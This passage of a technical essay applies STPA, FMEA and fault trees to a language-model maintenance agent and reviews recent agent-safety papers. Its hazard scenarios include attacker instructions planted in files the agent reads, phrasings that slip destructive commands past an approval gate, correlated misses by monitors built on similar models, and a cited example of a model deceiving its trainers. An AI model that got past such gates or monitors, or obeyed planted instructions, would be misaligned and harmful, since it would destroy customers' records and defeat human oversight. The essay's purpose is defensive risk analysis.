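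### From one entry to its causes

In step four, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. Suppose the column in UCA-2 holds allergy notes that dentists typed in, and the company's new code no longer uses them.

The language model might have a false process model. Its memory file still lists db-2 as the staging database, although db-2 is now production, so it runs the migration there, expecting to test it on made-up patients. Leveson and Thomas insist that a scenario also explain why the information was wrong. In this case, nobody updates the file when the hosting firm moves a database. In one of their examples, an aircraft's brakes don't engage on landing because the controller's process model still has the aircraft in the air. The analyst has to explain that error too, for instance by adding that the wheels were sliding on a wet runway and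 barely turning.

Feedback may also be missing. The model is working on the right database but wrongly assumes that last night's backup includes the notes. The backup job has failed for three nights, and the hosting firm sends its warnings to an employee who left in the spring.

The model might also have conflicting instructions. Its standing instructions are to run a migration after every code change, so that the code and the database match. But on Tuesday the developer wrote that production must stay as it is until the practices have exported their notes. The model may not follow the newer message, especially if compaction has shortened it.

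Finally, a tool can execute a correct command wrongly. For example, the model correctly asks for the migration to run on staging, but the migration tool reads the database's address from a settings file, where another session has left the production address. This leads to H-5 without any unsafe control action by the model, and an investigator could not find the fault by reading only the model's requests. STPA therefore has the analyst look for such cases separately.

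Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors such as "stale memory" or "backup failure" instead of writing scenarios. The company permanently loses the notes only when the address is stale and the backups have also failed. To cover attacks, the analyst also asks how somebody could cause the same problem on purpose, for example by planting a false address in a file that the agent reads.

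### From a scenario to a rule

These scenarios lead to a requirement: before a migration removes anything from production, a complete and current copy must exist in a place the session cannot reach. A program can check this if the company states it as a condition on each request to run a migration:

allow ⇔ (D = ∅) or (db ≠ production) or (t_copy ≥ t_write).

Here D is the set of tables and columns the migration would drop, db is the database it would change, t_copy is the time of the latest complete copy, and t_write is the time of the last change to the data in D. If none of the three conditions holds, the harness stops the migration and shows the developer what it would drop, because SC-1 permits such a deletion with approval.

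The scenarios determine how the program should get these values. It must identify the database by querying the server at the address the migration tool will use, because the memory file may be out of date. It should take t_copy from a verified backup, not from the backup schedule. The rule won't enforce the developer's Tuesday message, but it will make ignoring that message much less harmful.

Because the rule checks the actual state of the system, it also protects against causes that nobody listed. But a dentist might add a note between the check and the deletion, so the tool has to block changes in the meantime. The model could also drop the column with an ordinary database query, so either the check must cover that route too or the session must not have the production password.

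The idea of deriving such rules from STPA is older than language-model agents. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, Thomas (2012) wrote that STPA worked well on real systems but had no formal structure, and that people applied it ad hoc. His later slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, promoted a formal version that produces requirements a computer can run and check for gaps and contradictions. Its applications included a radiation therapy machine and an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft. For agents, *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proposes checking only safety-critical actions against formal constraints before they run, without formalising the rest of the agent's behaviour.

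### A calendar agent that leaks a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) follows one example from identifying the stakeholders to the finished rules. The agent in the example manages a calendar and resolves any clash that an edit creates. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" at noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then notifies the user's colleagues in an email that reveals details of the appointment, even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

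A second language model could screen outgoing emails. But the designers would have to anticipate the problem, and the screening model might not classify the title as sensitive or might block harmless messages.

Doshi and colleagues begin with what people value, as in the first step of STPA. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value prompt news of changes. This gives two requirements. Emails about an event may include only its essential details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify the other attendees. A program can't verify either requirement without definitions of "private" and "prompt".

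The privacy requirement becomes an information-flow rule, which attaches labels to data and tracks them wherever the data goes. All details of an event are private from people who aren't attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private, and an email must not include data that is private from its recipient. The program only has to check that Bob isn't on the appointment's list of attendees, not judge whether a medical treatment is embarrassing. The other requirement becomes an ordering rule that the agent must send one email to every attendee directly after each change to an event.

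These rules are easier to check than the requirements but don't mean quite the same thing. For example, an email with the wrong time would satisfy the ordering rule. The two rules can also conflict. The agent chose three o'clock because of the private appointment, so the new time is, strictly speaking, derived from private information, but Bob needs to know it. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, which could resolve the conflict but would require the user to answer another question.

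Their rules fall into four tiers. The last column of this table applies the same tiers to the maintenance agent.

| Tier | What it does | Calendar agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses automatically | Private data going into an email | Production records going into staging |
| Mustlist | Requires an action | An email to every attendee after a change | A comparison of the live code and the database after every migration |
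| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first notification to each attendee | A migration that only adds a column |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email | Dropping a column that has no other copy |

Developers can choose how strict to be. A cautious developer could block all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. A more flexible design could hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, and a developer who accepts some risk could permit emails that follow an approved template. Doshi and colleagues want the system to ask users for a decision only when that decision could lead to a real loss, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them. They also want a program separate from the agent to intercept and check every tool call.

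That program would need to know which data are private and which tools can send data out. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When Doshi and colleagues wrote, MCP had only a few optional labels for describing a tool, and its guidance was to treat tools as untrusted. They propose making labels compulsory for at least three things: what a tool can do, how confidential its data are, and whether its output is verified. A program could then block private data from reaching any tool labelled as able to send data out. If a tool's label says "unsure" for whether data are personal information, the program could ask the user.

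The rules were tested in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model covers the agent's steps, its tools and the labelled messages that pass between them. A condition called private_leak is true whenever private data reach a tool that isn't authorised to have them. Alloy's analyser tried every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email. With the rules and the required confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

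This result applies to a small formal model, not a working agent. Building the program that would intercept real tool calls and measuring how many questions users would face were still future work. The analyser would miss a leak that needs a longer sequence than it tried. The guarantee also depends on tools being labelled honestly. A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but Doshi and colleagues concede that an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification.

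They deliberately chose a narrow agent because nobody can state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. The maintenance agent is a harder case because it has a shell, and a single shell command can read a file, change a database and upload the result. Labelling the shell "can execute anything" would be accurate, but the program would then have to block or ask about most of the agent's work. The approach suits the migration tool much better because a program can examine each migration request in advance.

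### What informal analysis had missed

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to an assistant that recommends hiking trails. They chose it because it looked harmless and had few safeguards. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and they merged the hazards into 50. Some hazards were obvious, such as wrong answers. They say they would not have anticipated others, such as the assistant recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

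Their analysis also found a fault in one of their own remedies, a dashboard for monitoring the assistant, that an informal review could easily have missed. Nothing in the new design ensured that anyone would look at the dashboard regularly, or keep looking after too many false alarms. They then added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false ones, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

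Hong and colleagues present this as a position paper and ran no comparison with ordinary brainstorming, so the broad search may owe as much to the language model as to STPA. They also use the word "hazard" loosely. One of their 50 hazards is the lack of a central dashboard, which Leveson and Thomas would regard as a missing control. This loose usage partly explains why they list 50 hazards when the handbook recommends about seven to ten.

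*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published outline of how an AI company might argue that one of its internal agents is safe. In their safety frameworks, the leading companies mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Besides technical causes, Mylius identified human and organisational ones, such as competing goals and staff without the authority to enforce a procedure. He also found places where nobody would learn whether a command had worked.

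The outline was not presented as exhaustive, so its gaps are not surprising. Mylius also acknowledges that another systematic method might have found the same causes. Together, these studies are decent evidence that a structured search finds things people overlook, but they can't show that STPA finds more than other structured methods would.

### Labour, judgement and completeness

STPA produces a lot of documentation. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a system with only 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, one of each of the four types per command, and 320 loss scenarios, one of each of four kinds per unsafe action. The eight-person dental software company has about 25 commands in its control structure, so a full analysis might contain 400 scenarios, more than the company will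 write.

Mylius replies that analysts can concentrate on the losses that matter most. He cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but hindsight makes it easier to judge what would have prevented an incident, and one of the study's two authors co-wrote the STPA handbook. Even an analysis of that size would be too much for most small companies. The dental software company could sensibly start with the few commands that can destroy or expose records, and leave the managing director's budget for later.

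The results also depend on who applies the method. The four types are the same for everyone, but the analyst has to think of the contexts. Somebody who doesn't know that dentists still want their old allergy notes won't write UCA-2. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Mylius answers the criticism that the method is subjective by arguing that data on advanced AI are scarce, so expert judgement may be the best option. That is a fair answer to people who want probabilities, but not to the concern that two experts might produce different lists. Neither Mylius nor Hong and colleagues had a second team repeat the analysis.

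Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". That is reasonable for the types themselves, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can only be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But the proof doesn't cover the contexts in which a command is unsafe, or any command or controller the analyst left out of her diagram. If she drew the migration tool as passive, her table would have no row for the tool dropping a database column on its own. A full table shows that she considered every type for every command she knew about, which an informal discussion can't show, but it doesn't prove that she found every danger.

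### Letting language models help

Much of this work is filling in a form, which language models do quickly. Hong and colleagues generated hazards for all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a picture of an aircraft's braking system and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions (78 per cent) and 49 of the scenarios (98 per cent) as correct and useful. Earlier studies had found that about half of such outputs, or fewer, were correct.

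The 98 per cent figure is hard to trust. The braking system came from the public handbook, which may have been in the model's training data. The prompt also included hazards from unrelated systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios dealt with these hazards, such as "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although Raeisdanaei and colleagues define a scenario as incorrect if it doesn't pertain to the system. Several of the examples they print are also single factors, which Leveson and Thomas warn against.

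The model did better at checking links between hazards and losses. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked it whether each of 75 pairs was linked, and it recognised every link in the handbook. It also suggested some extra ones. Leveson and Thomas seem to have overlooked at least one of these, the link between unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation (the hazard) and physical injury to a patient or non-patient (the loss).

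*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool designed to stop a language model from skipping parts of the analysis. The model first lists the losses, hazards, controllers and commands. Ordinary software then creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. Further checks flag vague words such as "adequate" and standards that aren't on a reference list.

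The slots can cover only the commands that the model listed. On three physical systems, including an infusion pump, GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183, even though both used the same software. DeepSeek-V3's answers for eight slots were cut off, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". A reviewer can find the cut-off answers in the log, but one who reads only the finished analysis could think the model had judged those slots not applicable.

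In meta-STPA, the study's analysis of such tools, the researchers derived eight principles for governing them, such as logging every call to the model and fixing the model version. When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models arrived at all eight principles and a weaker pair at three. However, the researchers counted principles by searching the text for keywords, so a model could score by using the right words without a sound analysis. They also report that they could not reproduce an early result. An exploratory run had suggested that the weaker models found all eight principles only when the prompt contained the full list. When the researchers repeated the test with fixed settings, the weaker models found three with the full list and six with no principles in the prompt.

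Instructions on how to do the analysis had a clearer benefit. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented citations or omitted types of unsafe control action. Adding 21 specific principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

A tool like this could draft the dental software company's table in an afternoon. The developer would still have to read up to several hundred entries, and she might soon approve them as carelessly as any other long list of requests. The model would also be working from her description. If she forgot to mention that dentists still rely on notes the code no longer uses, the draft would probably leave out UCA-2 even though every slot in the table was full.

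## Failure modes and fault trees when one component is a language model

STPA would give the dental software company a long list of dangerous commands, but it wouldn't show how often each is likely to occur or how much a second safeguard would help. Two older methods address those questions. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and work out what happens when each one fails. In fault tree analysis, they start from one bad outcome and work back to the combinations of events that could produce it. Engineers developed both methods for hardware whose parts fail in a few known ways and at measured rates, a description that fits a language model badly.

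### Failure mode and effects analysis

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps. The analyst lists what the system has to do and the ways each part could fail to do its share, called failure modes. She records the causes and effects of each failure mode. She then scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of occurrence and the difficulty of detection, commonly from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Finally, she proposes remedies, normally starting with the failure modes that have the highest numbers.

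For the maintenance agent, the table might begin like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Drops an instruction during compaction | The model changes production too early | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
| Model | Describes its own code change wrongly | The developer wastes an hour | 3 | 8 | 5 | 120 |
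| Model | Runs a migration on production, expecting staging | Dentists' notes disappear from the live database | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Backup job | Stops running, and the warning reaches nobody | None, until someone needs the backup | 2 | 4 | 9 | 72 |

Filling in the first three columns is useful in itself, because it makes the company ask how anyone would learn that the backups had stopped. The multiplication is the weak part, because here it ranks a wasted hour above the loss of patients' notes.

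The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying treats it as if it were. If the company labelled its worst severity 20 instead of 10, the order of severities would stay the same, but the lost notes would score 160 and move to the top of the table. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary label, it is a poor guide to what to fix first. Multiplying also hides differences between failures, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 distinct products. A minor failure with scores of 2, 4 and 10 gets the same 80 as the lost notes. It is safer to sort by severity first and use the other two scores only to order failures within a severity class.

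Language models can draft these tables, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) lists inconsistent scores among the models' limitations, so a person has to check the drafts.

FMEA is also limited because it covers one failure at a time, and better scoring wouldn't fix that. The stopped backup job looks nearly harmless on its own, because the company permanently loses the notes only if a migration also runs on the wrong database.

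### Fault trees

Fault trees are designed for such combinations. Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to use them on a large scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) takes that study as its model for estimating the probability of a catastrophe in a complex system.

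An analyst starts a fault tree by writing the outcome she wants to prevent, called the top event, at the top of the page. Below it she writes the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. (These logic gates are unrelated to the approval gate, where a developer approves commands.) She continues downwards until she reaches basic events, which she doesn't need to divide further.

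For the maintenance agent, let the top event be the permanent destruction of customer records. Three events must all happen, so an AND gate joins them, and each has an OR gate beneath it:

- The model requests a destructive command on production, because its memory file holds a stale address, or it takes a column for unused, or a file contains an attacker's instructions.
- The approval gate lets the command run, because the command isn't on the developer's list, or she approves it by mistake.
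- Recovery fails, because the backup job has stopped, or the session has deleted the backups too.

A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not cause it if any one of them were missing. In this tree, one is a stale address, a command missing from the list and a stopped backup job. The tree has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 minimal cut sets with three events each, so no single mistake destroys the records. Analysts look for the shortest cut sets first, because those show where the system has the least protection. Real trees are much larger. The 126 trees in *JFTA-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can follow fault trees to diagnose a malfunction, have 140 nodes on average.

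### A worked example

The following figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements. The model attempts a destructive command on production in 1 per cent of sessions. The approval gate misses 10 per cent of those attempts. Recovery fails in 5 per cent of the cases that get past it. The probability of a permanent loss in one session is then

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00005,

or one in 20,000. A company that runs 30 sessions a day will pass 10,000 sessions in about eleven months. If the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one permanent loss in that time is

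1 − (1 − 0.00005)^10,000 ≈ 0.39.

Suppose that the password the agent uses for production also gives access to the backups, as it does at the dental software company. If every destructive command that gets past the approval gate also destroys the backups, recovery always fails and the loss rate is 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. If this happens in only a tenth of cases, recovery fails with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145.

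| How often the deletion takes the backups too | Recovery fails | Permanent losses per session | At least one loss in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 5% | 0.00005 | 39% |
| In a tenth of cases | 14.5% | 0.000145 | 77% |
| Always | 100% | 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

The company could rent a better model. A model that made half as many destructive attempts would reduce the chance of a loss in the first row from 39 per cent to 22 per cent. It would make almost no difference in the last row, where the chance would still be over 99 per cent.

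Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is conditional on the events before it. The 10 per cent has to be the approval gate's miss rate on the destructive commands this model sends, which may be harder to spot than commands invented for a test. The 5 per cent has to apply to recovery after this type of deletion.

The results also look more precise than they are. Suppose the company knows only that destructive attempts occur in 0.5 to 2 per cent of sessions, that the approval gate misses 5 to 18 per cent of them, and that recovery fails 1 to 25 per cent of the time. The chance of a loss over 10,000 sessions then ranges from about 2.5 per cent, with all three rates at their lowest, to near certainty, with all three at their highest. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than any single row, because an error in the attempt rate shifts every row in the same direction.

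### Common causes

The shared password is a common-cause failure, like the cost-cutting that disabled several safeguards at Bhopal. An analyst who draws the approval gate and the backups in separate boxes and multiplies their failure rates will miss it. She should first check each pair of safeguards for anything they share, such as a password, a server, a supplier or a person.

A second approval gate helps less when both gates miss commands for the same reason. If each gate misses 10 per cent of destructive commands and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. Reliability engineers often correct such figures with a beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that they attribute to a cause it shares with the other part. With a beta factor of one tenth, 1.8 per cent of the commands get past both gates. With a beta factor of one half, 5.3 per cent do, which is about half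 of what a single gate would miss.

Two gates built on similar models could easily have a high beta factor. The models may share much of their training text, receive the same prompt, and read the same misleading file. If one gate misclassifies a deletion as routine test cleanup, the other will probably make the same error.

The best measurements of this effect come from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a study by independent researchers who registered their hypotheses in advance. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and used ordinary code to check whether each agent had broken the rules of its task. When both agents used the same model, the first failed on 39.4 per cent of missions and the second on 37.2 per cent. Both failed on 36.3 per cent of missions, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures were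 independent.

Some of that overlap could come from the handover, because the second agent has to work with any bad result from the first. But the association also appeared in two other arrangements, where the agents received the task separately and never saw each other's output. Using a different model for one agent weakened the association in all three arrangements. Choosing that model from another company brought no consistent further benefit.

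Using a different model didn't help much either. With models from two companies, the agents still failed together on 33 per cent of missions, compared with 14 per cent for independent agents. Presumably some missions were hard for every agent, and swapping the model doesn't change that. These agents were doing tasks, not reviewing commands, and the main model was a small one that failed often, so the rates can't be used directly in a fault tree for approval gates. They are still a good reason not to assume independence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites this study in advising engineers not to multiply component reliabilities without evidence that the failures are independent.

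Engineers who don't assume that agents fail independently can instead use a method from Bhardwaj and colleagues. It counts how often pairs and triples of agents succeed together, then calculates the lowest reliability compatible with those counts. Four agents all succeeded together on 53 per cent of missions. Pair counts alone guaranteed a reliability of only 25 per cent, and adding triples raised this to 41 per cent. That figure is cautious, but the more familiar approach of fitting a standard formula for the dependence can be much worse. In a simulation where the formula was wrong, more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. Its supposed lower limit was below the true reliability in 36 per cent of trials with 250 missions each, but in only 1 per cent of trials with 2,000.

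### What a language model changes

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most failure modes in advance. That works for a valve, which can stick open, stick shut or leak, but a language model can write any command its tools accept, so nobody can list all the wrong ones. Analysts have to work with broad classes instead, such as "right command, wrong database". STPA's four types of unsafe control action are a reasonable source of these classes and could serve as the model's rows in an FMEA table.

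A model's failure rate also varies with the situation, so it can't be treated as a fixed property like the breakdown rate of a type of pump. In the accidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, the situation explained far more of the variation in harm than the choice among five models did. The 1 per cent in the worked example is therefore an average over one company's sessions. Another company with the same model might see a rate ten times higher because its test suite uses the live database. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that testing an agent after rewording its prompt or adding a tool is in effect testing a different agent.

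Errors within a session tend to cluster. If the memory file gives the wrong address for staging, the model may run one command after another on production, and asking it to try again won't help. Sessions can also affect each other because they load the same file, which weakens the calculation for 10,000 sessions. At a loss rate of 0.00005 per session, the expected number of losses is 0.5 whether or not the sessions are independent. But if losses cluster, the chance of at least one is below 39 per cent, and when losses do occur, there are likely to be several.

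Such clustering also appears in field data on other AI systems. Pan and colleagues analysed how often self-driving cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. After they allowed for mileage, the monthly counts for Pony AI had about three times the variance that independent events would have produced, and those for Waymo about twice. For Cruise and Zoox, the variance was close to that of independent events.

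A failure rate is nearly meaningless when there are attackers, because they choose the input. If one phrasing in a thousand gets a destructive command past the approval gate, random testing will give a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it every time. In the tree above, it is better to treat the event on the attacker's instructions branch as certain to happen eventually, so preventing the loss depends on the other two branches.

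### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the company runs its agent on staging n times and sees no destructive command. The true rate p could still be above zero, because the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean runs the bound is about 3 per cent, and after 300 it is 1 per cent. Bhardwaj and colleagues give 1.8 per cent for 200 clean runs, slightly more than 3/200 (1.5 per cent), because they use a stricter two-sided interval.

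Confirming the loss rate of 0.00005 directly would take about 60,000 sessions without a loss. With the fault tree, the company can instead test each branch separately. It can send the approval gate 100 destructive commands and count how many get through, and it can practise restoring a backup. These tests need only hundreds of trials because they don't require three unlikely events to coincide.

The bound assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same few tasks aren't independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard warnings from the official pages of nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs, which would give a bound of about 3 per cent. But the other models' mistakes clustered by chemical. All seven of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were on one chemical, and a small Qwen model failed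 on the same three chemicals every time. If each chemical counts as only one independent run, the bound for GPT-5-mini is 28 per cent. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that the effective number of runs lies somewhere between the number of chemicals and the number of calls.

The test tasks also have to resemble the agent's real work and occur in roughly the same proportions. A staging database with 50 invented patients may be too small to trigger compaction, as Summer Yue's test inbox was. The bound stops applying when the model, the prompt or a tool changes, and it never covered attacks. It is also misleading if the team checks the results every day and stops testing as soon as they look good. Some statistical methods remain valid under such stopping, and Bhardwaj and colleagues include one.

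*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. This is sensible, but an observed rate of zero stays zero when multiplied, so the company should apply the factor to the upper bound on the rate. For example, if 300 clean runs give an upper bound of about 1 per cent, a factor of 5 would mean planning for destructive attempts in up to 5 per cent of sessions. The factor is a guess, and it doesn't protect against hazards that the simulation didn't contain.

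### Published analyses of agents

The 2025 and 2026 literature contains several FMEA-style tables for agents, but hardly any fault trees with measured rates. Pan and colleagues list 12 failure modes with their causes, warning signs and controls. For "unsafe actions", the causes include excess permissions and a mistaken target, the signs include an attempted destructive call, and the controls include a separate check on actions and the ability to undo them. They don't score the failure modes, which avoids misleading arithmetic but leaves the reader to decide which matter most. They also describe a case that a table of parts would handle badly, because no single part appears to have failed. A maintenance assistant fetches an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

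Writers who do attach scores run into the old problems. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example in which a model learns to deceive its trainers. Severity is catastrophic, occurrence is "low but non-zero", detection is extremely unlikely, and the resulting score justifies a large investment. The investment may be right, but nobody has measured the occurrence, so the score depends almost entirely on the severity. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a different distortion, in a simple score that adds up weights for an agent's tools. Reading internal data has a weight of 0.5, and making irreversible changes, such as executing a trade, has a weight of 5. Ten harmless look-up tools therefore count as much as one that can move money. The paper proposes limiting how much the number of tools can add to the score.

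In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) calculate a residual risk score by multiplying five factors, including the frequency and severity of a threat, and dividing by the effectiveness of the controls. They derive that effectiveness from a simulation, as the ratio of the probability of catastrophe without the controls to the probability with them, and warn that overlapping controls need a joint model. Deriving effectiveness this way is better than picking a score, but the other factors are still default values. For a warehouse robot, the result is a score of 2,563,283, with no unit, and they tell readers to use such scores only for comparison.

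Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Reins AI, use FMEA differently in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, to sort problems while an agent is running. They ran an early-stage auditing agent 220 times on invented documents, some with planted errors, and sorted the findings by severity on a scale adapted from an American military standard. The system sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, so reviewers saw about one finding in 43. But faults in how the agent's stages fitted together hid the difference between documents with planted errors and clean ones, so the monitors couldn't tell them apart, and sorting by severity can't help with errors that the monitors never flag.

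The nearest thing to a fault tree with data is the study by Tunctürk and colleagues. They combined their three models by majority vote and calculated how often the vote should fail. They used a Bayesian network, which represents the same logic as a fault tree but also handles dependence and uncertain rates. The vote fails if the voting software fails or if at least two models do:

θ_system = θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ,

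where θ_V is the failure rate of the voting software and Φ is the probability that at least two models fail. However many models take part, the system can't be more reliable than the software that counts their votes.

| Set-up | Failures observed | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% |
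| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% |

The vote protected against the weakest model but wasn't clearly better than using GPT-5-mini alone. If the voting software failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini too. The only wrong vote occurred when a call to Gemini failed and the two remaining models had to agree. The network had no event for this fallback rule, so the analysis omitted the path that led to the only failure. The figures are weak evidence because they come from only nine chemicals. Counting by chemical instead of by run widens GPT-5-mini's range to between 0.4 and 34 per cent.

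### Guarantees across three layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build such calculations into an agent's design. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms and check whether the residents are drinking enough. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the user's intentions and the home's rules, before the robot has looked at anything. The second checks whether the robot may operate in the current conditions, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third limits speed and force while the robot moves. Each layer has a contract stating that if an assumption holds, the layer will guarantee a property with a certain probability. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

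The probability that all three guarantees hold is

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU,

where p_U is the probability for the first layer, p_O|U is the second's given that the first has held, and p_F|OU is the third's given that both have. This is the chain rule of probability and needs no independence, just as in the worked example above. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 it gives 0.857. If the company knows only how often each layer holds on its own, say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, it can still guarantee at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77.

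Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are the minimum, because the facts each check needs become available at different times. For example, a check on a plan cannot establish whether a corridor will be blocked an hour later. The argument is convincing for a robot, but the line between the second and third layers is less clear for the maintenance agent. Just before a migration runs, the harness could check in a single step which database is connected and what the migration would drop.

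The numerical illustration also contains mistakes. One formula, which adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, is presented as a lower bound, but it gives 0.830, which is above the 0.826 from a calculation described as exact. The formula is an upper bound because it leaves out the cases in which all three layers fail together. Another calculation described as exact gives 0.857 because the two calculations use conflicting inputs. One uses a value of 0.94 for the second layer, which implies that the first two layers fail together in 4.3 per cent of cases, while the other assumes 2 per cent. These mistakes don't affect the chain rule, but they show how hard it is to choose consistent figures for layers that depend on each other.

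All three layers must hold for the robot to be safe, so an OR gate joins their failures. If the layers tend to fail on the same occasions, there are fewer occasions on which any of them fails, so assuming independence overstates the risk. Two redundant approval gates fail only when both miss. Correlation makes that more likely, so assuming independence understates their risk.

The proposal has not been tested experimentally. Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates usable today. Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the conditional probabilities from an agent's logs, where each step depends on the last. A new model would also require new estimates.

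### Choosing a method

Direct comparisons of the three methods are scarce. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students apply FMEA, fault trees and STPA to the software of a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more software safety requirements with STPA than with either other method, but it took them longer. Their ratings of how easy the methods were to understand and use didn't differ significantly. The experiment counted requirements, which STPA is designed to produce, and didn't test which method prevents more accidents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison on an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA revealed hazards that a standard aviation process had missed, but Leveson, who developed STPA, led that study. No comparable experiment on language-model agents seems to exist. Hong and colleagues report that developers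 of machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA.

The choice therefore depends mainly on what each method can represent. STPA is the best starting point for an agent because it can find hazards that arise when every part is working, such as a test suite that clears the live database. FMEA suits the ordinary parts around the model, such as backup jobs, credentials and the migration tool, which have a short list of ways to fail. It is also quick enough for a small company to finish, though the risk priority numbers deserve little weight.

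A fault tree is worth drawing for the one or two losses the company could not survive. Its probabilities will be rough if it includes the model, but the cut sets don't depend on them. An afternoon spent on the tree would show the dental software company that a single password gives access to both the records and their backups, and the company could act on that without knowing any failure rates.

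## Choosing controls: removing the hazard, restricting the agent or instructing it

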